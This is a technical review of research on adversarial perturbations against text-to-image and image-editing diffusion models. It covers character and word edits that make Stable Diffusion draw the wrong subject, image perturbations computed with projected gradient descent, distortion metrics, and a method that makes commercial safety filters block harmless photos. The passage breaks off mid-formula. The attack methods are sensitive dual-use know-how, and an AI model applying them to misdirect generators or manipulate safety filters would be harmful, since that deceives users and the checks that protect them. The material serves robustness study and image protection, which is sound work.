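# How much distortion it takes to stop or misdirect text-to-image models

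## Where a perturbation enters an image generator, and how its size is measured

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Anyone can download and run Stable Diffusion, the best-known open example. Commercial services such as OpenAI's GPT-Image and Google's Gemini also edit photographs that users upload. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a prompt or an image, computed to make such a model fail in a chosen way. The model may return nothing, a ruined picture, or a picture of something other than what the user asked for.

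The idea of perturbing an image comes from research on image classifiers. Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that almost any picture can be changed, too faintly for people to see, so that the classifier gives a different answer. For about a decade, researchers studied such changes mainly as a security threat. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys the reverse use, in which the owner of an image adds the perturbation to stop other people's software from recognizing, copying or editing it. The owner is often an artist or someone who posts photographs of themselves. The same calculation can therefore be called an "attack" in one paper and "protection" in another.

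### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Most current work on these perturbations concerns diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the version that later systems build on. Training starts from a real image $x_0$ and mixes in random noise $n$, in a proportion that depends on a step number $t$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;n$$

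The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from close to 1 towards 0, so the image fades as the noise grows. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps. At step 500 of their schedule, the image has a weight of about 0.28 and the noise has a weight of 0.96. By step 1,000, the image's weight is below 0.01. A network called the denoiser receives $x_t$ and $t$ and predicts the noise. It is trained to reduce the squared error of that prediction.

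Generation reverses this process. The program starts with pure noise, uses the denoiser to predict the noise in it, removes a portion, and repeats until a picture remains. A thousand passes are slow, so a common variant skips steps, which lowers quality somewhat. *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (Truong, Dang and Le, 2024) describes this variant.

A network called a text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers, which the denoiser uses at every step. Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model that places pictures and captions in a shared space where matching pairs lie close together. At each step, the denoiser makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the program amplifies the difference to make the picture match the prompt more closely.

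A pixel-space diffusion model denoises the colour values themselves, which takes a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) moved the process into a compressed representation, reasoning that most of the data in an image describes detail people barely perceive. An encoder shrinks the image, the denoiser works on the small version, and a decoder expands the result into pixels. With a downsampling factor of 8, an image 512 pixels on a side becomes a grid 64 cells on a side. When generating an image, the model always uses the decoder but needs the encoder only if someone supplies a picture.

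In image-to-image editing, the program adds noise to a picture the user supplies and starts denoising from there instead of from pure noise, as Meng, He and colleagues (2021) showed in *SDEdit*. More noise makes the result more realistic but less faithful to the original, and they found that starting 30 to 60 percent of the way along the noise schedule worked well for reasonable inputs. In a latent diffusion model, the encoder reads the picture before this noise is added, so a perturbation reaches the encoder intact. Personalization changes the model itself. In *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022), a user fine-tunes the generator on three to five images of a subject, paired with a rare word. Prompts containing that word then produce the subject in new settings.

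### Four ways in

The prompt is the most direct place to interfere. A few stray characters can shift the text encoder's output, and the rest of the model then works from that shifted output. The person who adds this kind of perturbation is either the user or someone who can alter what the user types.

With a photograph, the owner usually adds the perturbation before posting the picture, and a stranger later uploads it to an editor. Because the editor's weights are fixed, the perturbation has to mislead the encoder or the denoiser during that edit. Zhang, Chen and colleagues call this a first-mover disadvantage because the owner commits to a perturbation before release, and the stranger can then compress the file, clean it or pick another editor.

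Perturbing training images is a different problem because the target model does not exist yet. The perturbation must distort the weights learned during training or fine-tuning enough to damage images later generated from new prompts. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) uses this difference to distinguish artist protection from most research on adversarial robustness, which assumes access to a finished model.

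The last entry point is outside the generator, in the safety filter that commercial editors apply to an uploaded image before editing it. *MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) perturbs harmless photographs so that this filter classifies them as prohibited. The edit then never starts, whatever instruction a stranger gives.

For images, Zhang, Chen and colleagues put all of this into two conditions. Write $x$ for the original, $\tilde x$ for the perturbed version, $d$ for a measure of distance and $\epsilon$ for the perturbation budget. Let $g$ stand for whatever processing happens after release, $F$ for the unwanted system and $y$ for the output its user wants:

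$$d(x,\tilde x)\le\epsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad F(g(\tilde x))\neq y$$

The change must be small but still make the system fail. To make these requirements precise, researchers have to choose $d$, decide which processing $g$ to allow, and define what counts as failing to produce $y$.

### Three outcomes under one name

Papers tend to report "success" for very different results. One is a refusal, where a filter blocks the request and the user gets no image. Another is a spoiled image, where the model runs but returns something full of noise or false texture. The model may also return a clean, plausible image of the wrong thing.

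*Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (2025) counts protection as successful only if the edited output is noisy and unrelated to the original picture. In its experiments, most edits of protected images fell far short of that standard and followed the prompt. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) instead aims to make the editor work from other content, which its perturbation plants in the image.

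To trigger a refusal, a perturbation only has to push one classifier's score over a threshold. Steering a generator towards particular wrong content is more specific, and there is no reason to expect the same size of perturbation to be enough for both. A refusal is also better for the person in the photograph, because it keeps her face out of the fake altogether. A slightly smeared fake may be as harmful as a sharp one, even if a similarity score shows a large change.

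### What the maker of the perturbation can see

Someone with white-box access to a model, meaning its weights and gradients, can calculate which direction to change each colour value to make the failure worse, then take many small steps in that direction while staying within the budget. With black-box access, they can use only the model's inputs and outputs. Trial and error is still possible in principle, but Nasery and colleagues estimate that it would take thousands of queries per image on a commercial editor, at 15 to 30 seconds each, and cost over 50 dollars in total.

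The practical alternative is to compute the perturbation on an open model and rely on transfer, meaning that it also affects a different model. Zhang, Chen and colleagues add a gray-box level, where the two models share a component such as a public encoder. They also point out that, while the white-box attacker is the worst case for someone defending a model, the black-box test is the demanding one for someone protecting a photograph, because they can rarely inspect the service that will process it.

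Perturbations made against classifiers often transfer to other models, but Nasery and colleagues report that those made against diffusion models generally do not. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2026) likewise found, in *IPV-Bench*, a benchmark of image-to-video generators, that no perturbation measurably affected more than two of four generators. A distortion budget that suffices in a white-box test is therefore best read as the minimum that might suffice against other models.

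### Measuring the change to an image

A digital image normally stores three colour values per pixel, each from 0 to 255. The usual budget caps how much each value can change, without limiting how many values change. A budget of 16/255 lets every value move up to 16 levels in either direction, or 6.3% of its range, so a value of 128 can end up anywhere from 112 to 144.

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, summarizes the change over the whole image. *BlurGuard* (2025) gives the standard formula. With MSE for the average squared change per colour value, it is

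$$\text{PSNR} = 20\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{255}{\sqrt{\text{MSE}}}\right)$$

in decibels, and higher means closer to the original. If every value moves by the full budget, $\sqrt{\text{MSE}}$ equals the budget. At 16/255 that gives $20\log_{10}(255/16)$, or about 24 dB, and each halving of the budget adds 6 dB. If each value instead moves by a random amount spread evenly between minus and plus the budget, the average squared change is a third as large and PSNR rises by 4.8 dB.

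| Budget | Share of the range | PSNR, every value at the limit | PSNR, random moves within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.8% | 42.1 dB | 46.9 dB |
| 4/255 | 1.6% | 36.1 dB | 40.9 dB |
| 8/255 | 3.1% | 30.1 dB | 34.8 dB |
| 16/255 | 6.3% | 24.0 dB | 28.8 dB |

Published measurements fit this arithmetic. Li and colleagues measured 28.9 dB for random noise at 16/255. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026) reports 45.1 dB for a protective perturbation at 2/255, which falls between the two figures in the first row.

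PSNR ignores where the changes fall and what pattern they make. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the two images in brightness, contrast and local structure, and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares the internal activations that the two images produce in a neural network trained to classify pictures. *AEROBLADE* (2024) describes the calculation as taking the difference between activations at several layers, averaging over positions and adding up the layers. Despite its name, LPIPS is a distance, so it is 0 for identical images and higher for more different ones.

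*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) compared such measures with a large set of human judgments and found that network features beat PSNR, SSIM and the other older measures by wide margins. LPIPS is therefore the better guide when the measures disagree about visibility. It is a less independent check when a method uses it as a constraint. The perturbation in *Beyond User-Side Defenses* has an excellent LPIPS score of 0.010, but the tool that made it had an LPIPS limit built in.

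### Why equal budgets look different

Li and colleagues gave five protection methods the same budget of 16/255 and measured the protected images. PhotoGuard, Mist and EditShield target image editors or style imitation, while I2VGuard and VGMShield target video generators.

| Perturbation at 16/255 | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2VGuard | 35.1 dB | 0.929 | 0.093 |
| EditShield | 34.3 dB | 0.870 | 0.180 |
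| Random noise | 28.9 dB | 0.688 | 0.196 |
| PhotoGuard | 31.9 dB | 0.819 | 0.200 |
| VGMShield | 31.8 dB | 0.812 | 0.243 |
| Mist | 27.1 dB | 0.713 | 0.358 |

Part of the spread arises because the methods use different amounts of the distortion they are allowed. I2VGuard changed a typical colour value by about 4.5 levels and Mist by about 11, as calculated from PSNR, although both could have used 16.

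That cannot be the whole explanation, because the measures rank the rows differently. Random noise changes the pixels more than VGMShield does and has the worst SSIM in the table, yet its LPIPS is lower than VGMShield's. LPIPS depends on the pattern of the perturbation as well as the amount. *Unlearnable Faces* (2026), a study of face photographs perturbed to protect against unauthorized training, shows this with three methods capped at 8/255. A fine-grained perturbation and a smoother one had nearly the same PSNR, 32.9 and 32.7 dB, but LPIPS values of 0.104 and 0.161. The third method, which produces a structured pattern, reached an LPIPS of 0.240.

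The distortion also depends on the image being perturbed. Li and colleagues measured an average LPIPS across methods of 0.17 on artworks and 0.27 on natural scenes. Perturbations are easier to see on open sky or smooth skin than in dense detail, so they are harder to hide in portraits.

Some budgets do not cap the change to individual values. One method in *Unlearnable Faces* limits the total squared change instead, and its largest change to a single value was 43.7 levels, more than five times the per-value cap in the other methods. Numbers from different kinds of budget cannot be compared without a conversion.

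Some studies now compare methods by visibility instead. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026) plots protection against LPIPS and scales its perturbation down to trace the trade-off. *Universal Image Immunization* measured how visible its perturbation was at 10/255 and set a separate budget of 22/255 for a competing method that scales its changes by LPIPS. Comparing the budgets alone would make the competitor look more than twice as intrusive.

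### Measuring the change to a prompt

A character or word can't be shifted by 1%, as a colour value can. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) sorts changes to text by whether they alter characters, words or whole sentences. The simplest measure of a change's size is the number of characters or words changed.

The number of edits doesn't measure how much a prompt's meaning has changed. Changing "cat" to "car" takes one letter, but a model that then draws a car has followed the prompt correctly. A fair test needs a change after which a human reader would still expect the original picture, so studies also measure how similar the two prompts are in meaning. They usually use cosine similarity. A text encoder turns both prompts into vectors, and the cosine of the angle between them is 1 when they point in the same direction.

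Using the generator's own text encoder for this can mislead, because one of the attacks that Zhang, Hu and colleagues review works by pushing this similarity as low as possible. For that attack, a low score shows that the model's representation of the prompt moved, but not that the meaning changed for a reader. People or a separate language model have to judge that. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also complain that most prompt attacks are easy to notice, since they add a nonsense word or rewrite the whole prompt.

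### Measuring the damage to the output

FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares two collections of images. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced it. One passes real and generated images through a classification network called Inception, and summarizes each collection's features by a mean ($m_r$, $m_g$) and a covariance matrix ($C_r$, $C_g$). The distance between the two summaries is

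$$\text{FID} = \lVert m_r-m_g\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(C_r+C_g-2\,(C_rC_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

A low FID means that the generated images resemble real ones as a group. A perturbation meant to spoil pictures should raise it.

CLIP similarity can be computed for a single image. CLIP-T is the cosine similarity between a generated image and its prompt, and CLIP-I is the similarity between a generated image and reference images. Neither comes close to 1 in ordinary use, so a drop is meaningful only relative to ordinary scores. In tests by Ruiz and colleagues, real photographs of the same subject scored 0.885 on CLIP-I, while images from a personalized Stable Diffusion model scored 0.803 on CLIP-I and 0.305 on CLIP-T.

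FID and CLIP-T detect different failures. If a model generates sharp pictures of the wrong objects, CLIP-T should fall, but FID can look normal. Noise over a recognizable scene may raise FID while barely changing CLIP-T. Refusals produce no image to score, so evaluators count them instead.

Many papers also use PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS to compare the edit of the protected image with the edit of the original, where a larger difference is better. In *Universal Image Immunization*, the goal is a high PSNR between the original and protected images but a low PSNR between their edits, so 17 dB would be very poor for the first comparison and good for the second.

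A nonzero distance can also come from sampling alone. Li and colleagues scored videos with FVD, the video counterpart of FID. To set a noise floor, they compared random resamples of unprotected videos with one another and took the 95th percentile of those distances. They tested 20 combinations of protection method and generator, all at 16/255, and four scored above the floor, at 1.1 to 1.6 times its value.

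## Experiments that change a few characters or words of the prompt

When someone generates a picture from scratch, the prompt is the only input to perturb. On early versions of Stable Diffusion, two or three well-chosen character edits often produce a picture that no longer matches the original description, while random characters do little. The main difficulty is therefore finding the right edit. What counts as a failure is also disputed, because an edit that turns "bear" into "beer" changes the request.

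### Searching with the text encoder alone

Letters can't be changed in small steps along a gradient as colour values can, and trying every possibility is impractical. The 95 printable characters on an English keyboard make about 7.7 billion five-character strings, and testing each one would require generating new pictures.

Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, left the generator out of the search. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the prompt reaches the denoiser only through CLIP's public text encoder, so they looked for a five-character addition that moves the encoder's output as far as possible. With $c$ for the original prompt, $c'$ for the prompt with the addition and $\tau$ for the text encoder, the search minimizes

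$$\cos\big(\tau(c),\,\tau(c')\big)$$

They tried three search methods. Greedy search picks the five characters that lower the similarity most. A genetic algorithm keeps 20 candidate strings and mutates them over 50 rounds. Projected gradient descent (PGD) treats the choice of characters as if it were continuous and follows the gradient for 100 steps.

The researchers used 20 simple scenes supplied by ChatGPT as test prompts and generated 10 images for each. They scored every image by its CLIP similarity to the original prompt, so an attack can lower the score only if it changes the image, not just the encoder's output for the edited prompt.

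| Five added characters | Match with the original prompt | Match with one object chosen for removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.277 | 0.229 |
| Random | 0.271 | 0.223 |
| Greedy search | 0.255 | 0.204 |
| PGD | 0.226 | 0.189 |
| Genetic algorithm | 0.203 | 0.186 |

Random characters lowered the match with the prompt by 0.006, and the genetic algorithm lowered it by 0.074, about twelve times as much. The averages are rough because they come from only 20 prompts, but a gap that wide is probably not due to chance.

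The last column comes from a variant meant to erase one thing and keep the rest, such as the young man in "A snake and a young man". Zhuang and colleagues had ChatGPT write ten sentences ending in "and a young man", deleted the phrase from each, and compared the encoder's outputs with and without it. They kept the dimensions that moved in the same direction in all ten pairs and minimized the similarity along those dimensions only. The score for the chosen object fell, though by less than in the untargeted test. They showed examples in which the background survived but did not measure how well it was preserved.

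Adding a five-character string found by search, beginning with "E", to "A black bicycle against a brick wall" produced robots that resembled the one in the film *WALL-E*. To check whether the model had simply joined "wall" and "E", Zhuang and colleagues generated ten images from the same random seeds with more obvious additions. The score was 0.293 with no addition, 0.297 with "E", 0.291 with "WALLE", 0.285 with "-E" and 0.217 with the five-character string. The obvious additions barely changed the score, so the characters after "E" in the string must have mattered.

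### How the damage grows with each character

The pilot study fixed the size of the edit at five characters. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) varied it from one to four on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The paper measured edits by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. The prompts were captions from COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs. The search again minimized the similarity of the text encoder's outputs, but it could place an edit anywhere in the caption. It rejected any edit that created a new English word.

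| Characters changed | Similarity of the encoder's outputs | Picture against original caption | Picture against original photograph | Images that triggered the safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 31.5 | 73.3 | 0.64% |
| 1 | 55.9 | 27.5 | 65.4 | 0.96% |
| 2 | 33.2 | 23.0 | 57.2 | 2.16% |
| 3 | 20.4 | 19.5 | 51.6 | 2.52% |
| 4 | 12.8 | 17.4 | 48.3 | 2.70% |

The similarities in this table are cosines multiplied by 100. The damage starts with the first changed character, which lowers the similarity between image and caption by 4.0 points. The second lowers it by another 4.6, the third by 3.5 and the fourth by 2.0. The standard deviation across images also rises, from 2.9 with no edit to 5.8 with two, so two edits ruin the match for some captions and barely affect it for others.

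Four edits placed anywhere in the prompt lowered the score by 14 points here, while the five characters that Zhuang and colleagues added to the end lowered it by about 7 on the same scale. The comparison is rough because the captions and scoring models differ, but it fits the idea that an edit inside an important word is more effective than one added at the end.

These edits rarely made the model return nothing. The share of images that triggered the safety filter (last column) roughly quadrupled but stayed below 3%. The edits were meant to change the encoder's output, not to trigger the filter, so a search aimed at refusals might produce more of them.

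Abad Rocamora and colleagues also retrained the text encoder to keep the encoding of a misspelled sentence close to that of the correct one. With the new encoder, the match with the caption was 22.6 after three character edits, about the same as with the ordinary encoder after two. Retraining lowered the score on correctly spelled captions by half a point.

### Typos, look-alikes and sound-alikes

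In *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) restricted their prompt edits to mistakes a person might make. For example, "red" could become "rde" (a typo), "rêd" (a look-alike character) or "read" (a sound-alike).

They treated Stable Diffusion as a black box and judged each edit by the pictures. A prompt gives a different picture with every random seed, so they compared batches. One of their measures is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. Let $y_1,\dots,y_N$ be pictures from the original prompt, $y'_1,\dots,y'_N$ pictures from the edited one, and $s$ the cosine similarity of two pictures' features. Apart from a constant, the search maximizes

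$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}s(y'_i,y'_j)\;-\;\frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}s(y'_i,y_j)$$

The first measure is large when the new pictures resemble one another but not the old ones. The second is a t-test comparing the two batches' CLIP scores, which rate how well each picture matches the original prompt.

The program deletes each word of the prompt in turn, generates pictures without it, and ranks the words by how much each deletion affects the pictures. It then makes five random edits to the top-ranked word, keeps the edit with the largest effect, and moves on to the next word.

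In the first experiment, Gao and colleagues used 50 prompts from ChatGPT and 50 captions from the web, and raised the share of edited words from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. At rates below 50%, typos and look-alikes chosen with the better measures lowered the CLIP score more than twice as fast as random ones. On the web captions, random errors in every word did less damage than errors found by search. Look-alikes were the most effective edits and sound-alikes the least.

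In a second experiment, each search stopped once the effect passed a threshold. The experiment used 100 prompts from each of four collections, and the prompts averaged 9 to 12 words.

| Stopping measure | Typos: characters changed | Look-alikes | Sound-alikes | Success according to human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 1.8–1.9 | 1.2–1.4 | 3.6–4.3 | 70–84% |
| t-test | 2.1–3.0 | 1.8–2.4 | 5.0–5.9 | 76–86% |

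The reported numbers of edits are reliable, but the human success rates are probably too high. Three raters judged how well the original and the new picture matched the original text, and an attack counted as a success if the rating dropped by more than one point. The study did not compare two pictures made from the same unedited prompt, so ordinary variation between seeds could count as success. In one condition, the average CLIP score fell only from 27.6 to 26.1, yet the success rate based on human ratings was 80%.

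When Gao and colleagues misspelled important words by hand, many of the prompts still produced correct images. The search picks out the misspellings that cause errors, so its results don't mean that ordinary typos usually produce the wrong image.

They also tested whether the text encoder is the only weak point. For typos in the ChatGPT prompts, a search aimed at the encoder lowered the picture's match by 0.21 points for every point of text similarity lost, while a search aimed at the diffusion process lowered it by 0.46 points. An attacker who looks at finished pictures can therefore do more damage with a smaller shift in the encoder's output, but must run the generator many times.

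### Choosing whole words with a gradient

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Diffusion is Unstable*, replaced or added whole words and used gradients from the finished picture to choose them. This requires a way to make word choice continuous. For each position $k$ in the prompt, their program stores a score $\omega_{k,i}$ for every word $i$ in the vocabulary. It adds random noise $g_{k,i}$ from a Gumbel distribution and turns the scores into weights:

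$$w_{k,i}=\frac{\exp\big((\omega_{k,i}+g_{k,i})/T\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\omega_{k,j}+g_{k,j})/T\big)}$$

The program then feeds the model a weighted average of all the word vectors in place of a single word's vector. The average changes smoothly with the scores, so a gradient can pass back from the picture through the denoiser and the text encoder to the scores.

The lower the temperature $T$, the closer the average is to one real word. Without the noise, three words with scores of 2, 1 and 0 have weights of 67%, 24% and 9% at $T=1$. At $T=0.1$, the first word has more than 99.99% of the weight. The noise makes the program try other words early in the search. This technique is called the Gumbel-softmax relaxation.

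The search lowers the score that a CLIP-based image classifier gives the intended object until another category scores higher by a set margin. A mask keeps the search from changing the noun that names the object, so "salmon" has to stay in a prompt about salmon. Two penalties discourage clumsy sentences and large changes in meaning.

Du and colleagues tested the attack on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The short prompts read "A photo of" followed by the category. ChatGPT wrote the long prompts, which had up to 77 tokens (words or word fragments), and people checked them. The success rate is the share of categories for which the attack worked.

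| Prompt | Edit | Success | Text similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Random | 79.2% | 0.69 |
| Short | Searched | 91.1% | 0.72 |
| Long | Random | 41.4% | 0.94 |
| Long | Searched | 81.2% | 0.84 |

The 91.1% for short prompts is less impressive given that random edits already reach 79.2%. A prompt of four or five words has little context to keep the subject from changing. For long prompts, the search appears to double the success rate, but it also changed the text more than the random edits did. The results after 50 search steps instead of 100 allow a fairer comparison. The success rate was 68.7% at a text similarity of 0.97, so the searched prompts were closer to the originals than the randomly edited ones, and the attack still succeeded far more often.

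Du and colleagues don't report how often the classifier misjudged pictures from unedited prompts, so some of the successes may be classifier errors. They also tried some of the prompts on Midjourney and DALL·E 2, two commercial generators of the time, but showed only selected pictures.

They sorted the successful prompts into four patterns.

Du and colleagues compared each intermediate picture with the final one and found that some subjects take shape earlier in denoising than others. If a prompt names two subjects, the faster one may determine the image's outline and keep the slower one from appearing. In one prompt about a mountain, replacing "peak" with "peafowl" removed the mountain.

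In the second pattern, two subjects with similar outlines merge. The prompt "A silver salmon and a feather" produced a fish-shaped feather. To test whether the similar outlines caused this, the researchers began a picture with the salmon prompt and switched to "a photo of a feather" early in the process, which again produced a fish-shaped feather. When they switched to "a magician" at the same point, no magician appeared.

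The third pattern involves ambiguous words. The prompt "a photo of a bat" can produce an image of the animal, but "a photo of a bat and a ball" produces one of a baseball bat.

The fourth is word position. In a long description of clogs, replacing "footwear" with "pistol" produced a pistol, while replacing "Dutch" with "pistol" still produced clogs. This example is weak evidence about position, because "footwear" also describes a clog more closely than "Dutch" does. Du and colleagues tried to separate position from meaning by reordering "cat", "pistol" and "clogs" in a fixed sentence, and the order also changed the result.

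### Asking for a particular wrong object

Making a model drop the subject of a prompt is easier than making it draw a replacement chosen in advance. *Revealing Vulnerabilities in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks* (Zhang, Wang and Liu, 2024) opens with an example on Stable Diffusion 2.1 in which adding two words or substituting one turns the subject into a rooster, but the paper's measured results show that this is unusual.

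Their method has the model generate ten pictures of the target object, then moves the prompt's CLIP vector towards the vectors of those pictures. At each step, it rounds the adjustable word vectors to the nearest real vocabulary entries and calculates the gradient there, but applies the gradient to the unrounded vectors. Small changes can therefore add up until the rounding produces a different word. The vocabulary excludes the ten words closest in meaning to the target.

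They paired 100 prompts with ten targets, including a pizza, a tractor and a vampire, and generated ten images for each pair.

| Edit | Target in at least one of ten images | Average share of images with the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 added token | 4.8% | 1.6% |
| 2 added tokens | 14.6% | 5.6% |
| 3 added tokens | 24.4% | 11.0% |
| 5 added tokens | 35.1% | 17.9% |
| All prepositions replaced | 7.3% | 2.4% |
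| All verbs replaced | 14.7% | 6.8% |
| Every verb, preposition, adjective and adverb replaced | 44.8% | 25.7% |

About one image in 18 shows the target when the attacker adds two tokens, and only about one in four does even when the attacker rewrites everything except the nouns. The Gumbel-softmax method of Du and colleagues, adapted to this task with five added tokens, reached 4.8% in ten images.

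Zhang, Wang and Liu also tried to change the style of a picture while keeping its subject. Adding five tokens raised the rate at which the chosen style appeared from 17.5% to 28.3%. When the researchers dropped the term that protected the subject, that rate rose to 66.5%, but the share of images that still showed the right subject fell from 88% to 71%.

Their successful attacks fit the explanation that the model forms outlines early. They examined the model's attention map, which relates regions of the picture to the prompt, at the first denoising step. In 83.6% of the successful cases with one added token, they could already recognize the object in the map.

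### Does the edited prompt still ask for the same picture?

The main objection to all these experiments is that the generator may be correctly drawing what the altered prompt describes. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues allowed any two character edits, the search turned "bear" into "beer", "stop sign" into "shop sign" and "bananas" into "bandanas", and the model drew the new things correctly. So they adopted a rule from an earlier study by Chanakya, Harsha and Singh, who banned edits that create a new dictionary word. Under that rule the search produced "!rizzly bear", "scop sign" and "8hree teddy bears", and nearly any reader would still know what to draw. A few real words, such as "grads" for "grass", got through because the dictionary lacked them. Still, this experiment is the best evidence that the model fails when the prompt's meaning stays the same.

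The pilot study keeps all the original words and adds a nonsense string after them. A reader would probably ignore the string, but it could contain a hint. The *WALL-E* test was meant to check for this, although it covered only one prompt.

Gao and colleagues stuck to common mistakes for the same reason. They also tried two standard word-swapping methods from language research but dropped them because the swaps turned "a wooden chair" into "a wooden camera" and "a white cat" into "a white guy". Their control is still incomplete. They describe no dictionary check, so a typo can spell another word, and their own sound-alike example changes "red" to "read".

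The objection is strongest against the experiments with whole words. The mask in *Stable Diffusion is Unstable* keeps the original noun, but the search can add others. Most people who ask for "a bat and a ball" would expect sports equipment, so the missing animal is not a failure. The fish-shaped feather is a mistake, since the prompt describes two separate things, but it shows that the model has trouble combining objects more than that it is sensitive to a small change. The 91.1% and 81.2% figures include both kinds of case.

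Banning the ten nearest words in the targeted attacks still left many indirectly related ones. The successful additions include "pollo" (Spanish for chicken) for the rooster, "deere" (the tractor manufacturer) for the tractor and "spitfire" for the warplane. Zhang, Wang and Liu had CLIP classify the edited prompts. Those it classified as descriptions of the target succeeded 66.9% of the time, against 21.8% for all edited prompts. Much of the success seems to come from words that carry the target's meaning, at least for CLIP. No one tested whether a person who reads "deere" at the end of a sentence about a dog would think of a tractor.

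### Generators with larger text encoders

Nearly all of these numbers come from tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 or 2.1. In mid-2024, Zhang, Hu and colleagues surveyed the field and found only three methods for making a generator miss its subject, by Zhuang, Du and Gao and their respective colleagues. All three targeted Stable Diffusion. Newer models process prompts differently. *oboro* (2025), a paper on a newer generator, notes that Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 combine CLIP with T5, a language model that handles complex sentences better. An edit that distorts CLIP's output might leave T5's mostly unchanged.

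There is little evidence on such models. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model with two CLIP text encoders and no T5, by searching for edits that move both encoders' outputs. They show pictures for five captions with two changed characters each, and two of the five pictures are unrelated to the original.

*Evaluating Robustness in Latent Diffusion Models via Embedding–Level Augmentation* (Martirosyan and Karmanov, 2025) gives an example in which Stable Diffusion 3 produced very different pictures for "An image of dog in black" and "An image of dg in blak", which is missing two letters. One example can't show how often this happens. The paper's systematic tests used altered prompts written by GPT-4o, a language model, to compare generators fine-tuned with and without noise in the text encoders' output. The scores show which version stayed closer to a training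 image, but not how many misspellings either version can handle.

Two other studies from 2025 cover more recent generators, but neither measures the smallest edit that causes a failure. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) applied natural variations in wording, which were not selected for their effect, to several models and found Kolors the most stable and Playground v2.5 the least. *MetaLogic* (2025) tested reasoning about sentences in FLUX.1 and DALL·E 3, using 800 pairs of logically equivalent prompts to keep the meaning constant.

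None of these studies reports how many chosen characters it takes to mislead a generator that uses T5, and there may be no published count. The figures for early Stable Diffusion should not be used as a substitute. Some commercial services also rewrite prompts. DALL·E 3 expands a user's prompt before drawing, and the *MetaLogic* experiments had to include an instruction not to. Such rewriting could plausibly correct a misspelling before it reaches the image model, though that too would need testing.

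## Experiments that vary the perturbation budget on open image editors

Changing each colour value in an image by at most 4 levels can badly disturb an edit made by an open latent diffusion editor, if the editor's weights are available for computing the perturbation. Changes four times as large barely affect pixel-space diffusion models. Researchers measure this by setting a budget, searching for the most damaging perturbation within it, and repeating the search with another budget.

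### Projected gradient descent

Nearly all the perturbations in these experiments come from projected gradient descent (PGD), which the pilot study on prompts had to adapt to characters. PGD requires white-box access and an objective $L$, a number that rises as the perturbation gets closer to its goal. Write $x$ for the original image, $x^{k}$ for the image after $k$ steps, $\eta$ for the step size and $\epsilon$ for the budget. Each step computes

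$$x^{k+1}=\Pi_{\epsilon}\Big[x^{k}+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla L(x^{k})\big)\Big]$$

The program runs the current image through the model and works backwards to find the gradient $\nabla L$. For every colour value, the gradient gives the direction of change that would raise $L$ and how fast $L$ would rise. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every value moves by the same amount. The projection $\Pi_{\epsilon}$ then pulls back any value that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from the original or left the range from 0 to 255. To lower $L$, the program subtracts the step instead of adding it.

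*SPIN* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a budget of 8/255 and 20 steps of 1/255. At these settings, a pixel value that starts at 128 and always has a positive gradient reaches 136 after eight steps and stays there. If the gradient changes sign, the value can move back, so later steps can correct earlier ones.

The experiments also included random perturbations with the same budget as the optimized ones. On an editor based on Stable Diffusion 3, the PSNR between the edit of the original image and the edit of the perturbed image was 20.8 dB with random perturbations and 11.2 dB with optimized ones. A lower PSNR means the two edits differ more. On InstructPix2Pix, an older editor that follows written instructions, the figures were 19.8 and 10.9 dB. Most of the damage therefore comes from the direction of the changes, not their size.

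### Three objectives and their computing cost

PGD doesn't determine what $L$ should be. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Example Does Good*, wanted to protect paintings from imitation, and reasoned that the model should find the perturbed painting improbable as an image. Nobody can calculate that probability directly for a diffusion model. However, the loss used in training is an upper bound on its negative logarithm, so their method, AdvDM, raises the loss that training lowers. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the encoder, $\tilde x$ the perturbed image, $n$ the added noise and $\hat n$ the denoiser's prediction of it. For a latent diffusion model, AdvDM maximizes

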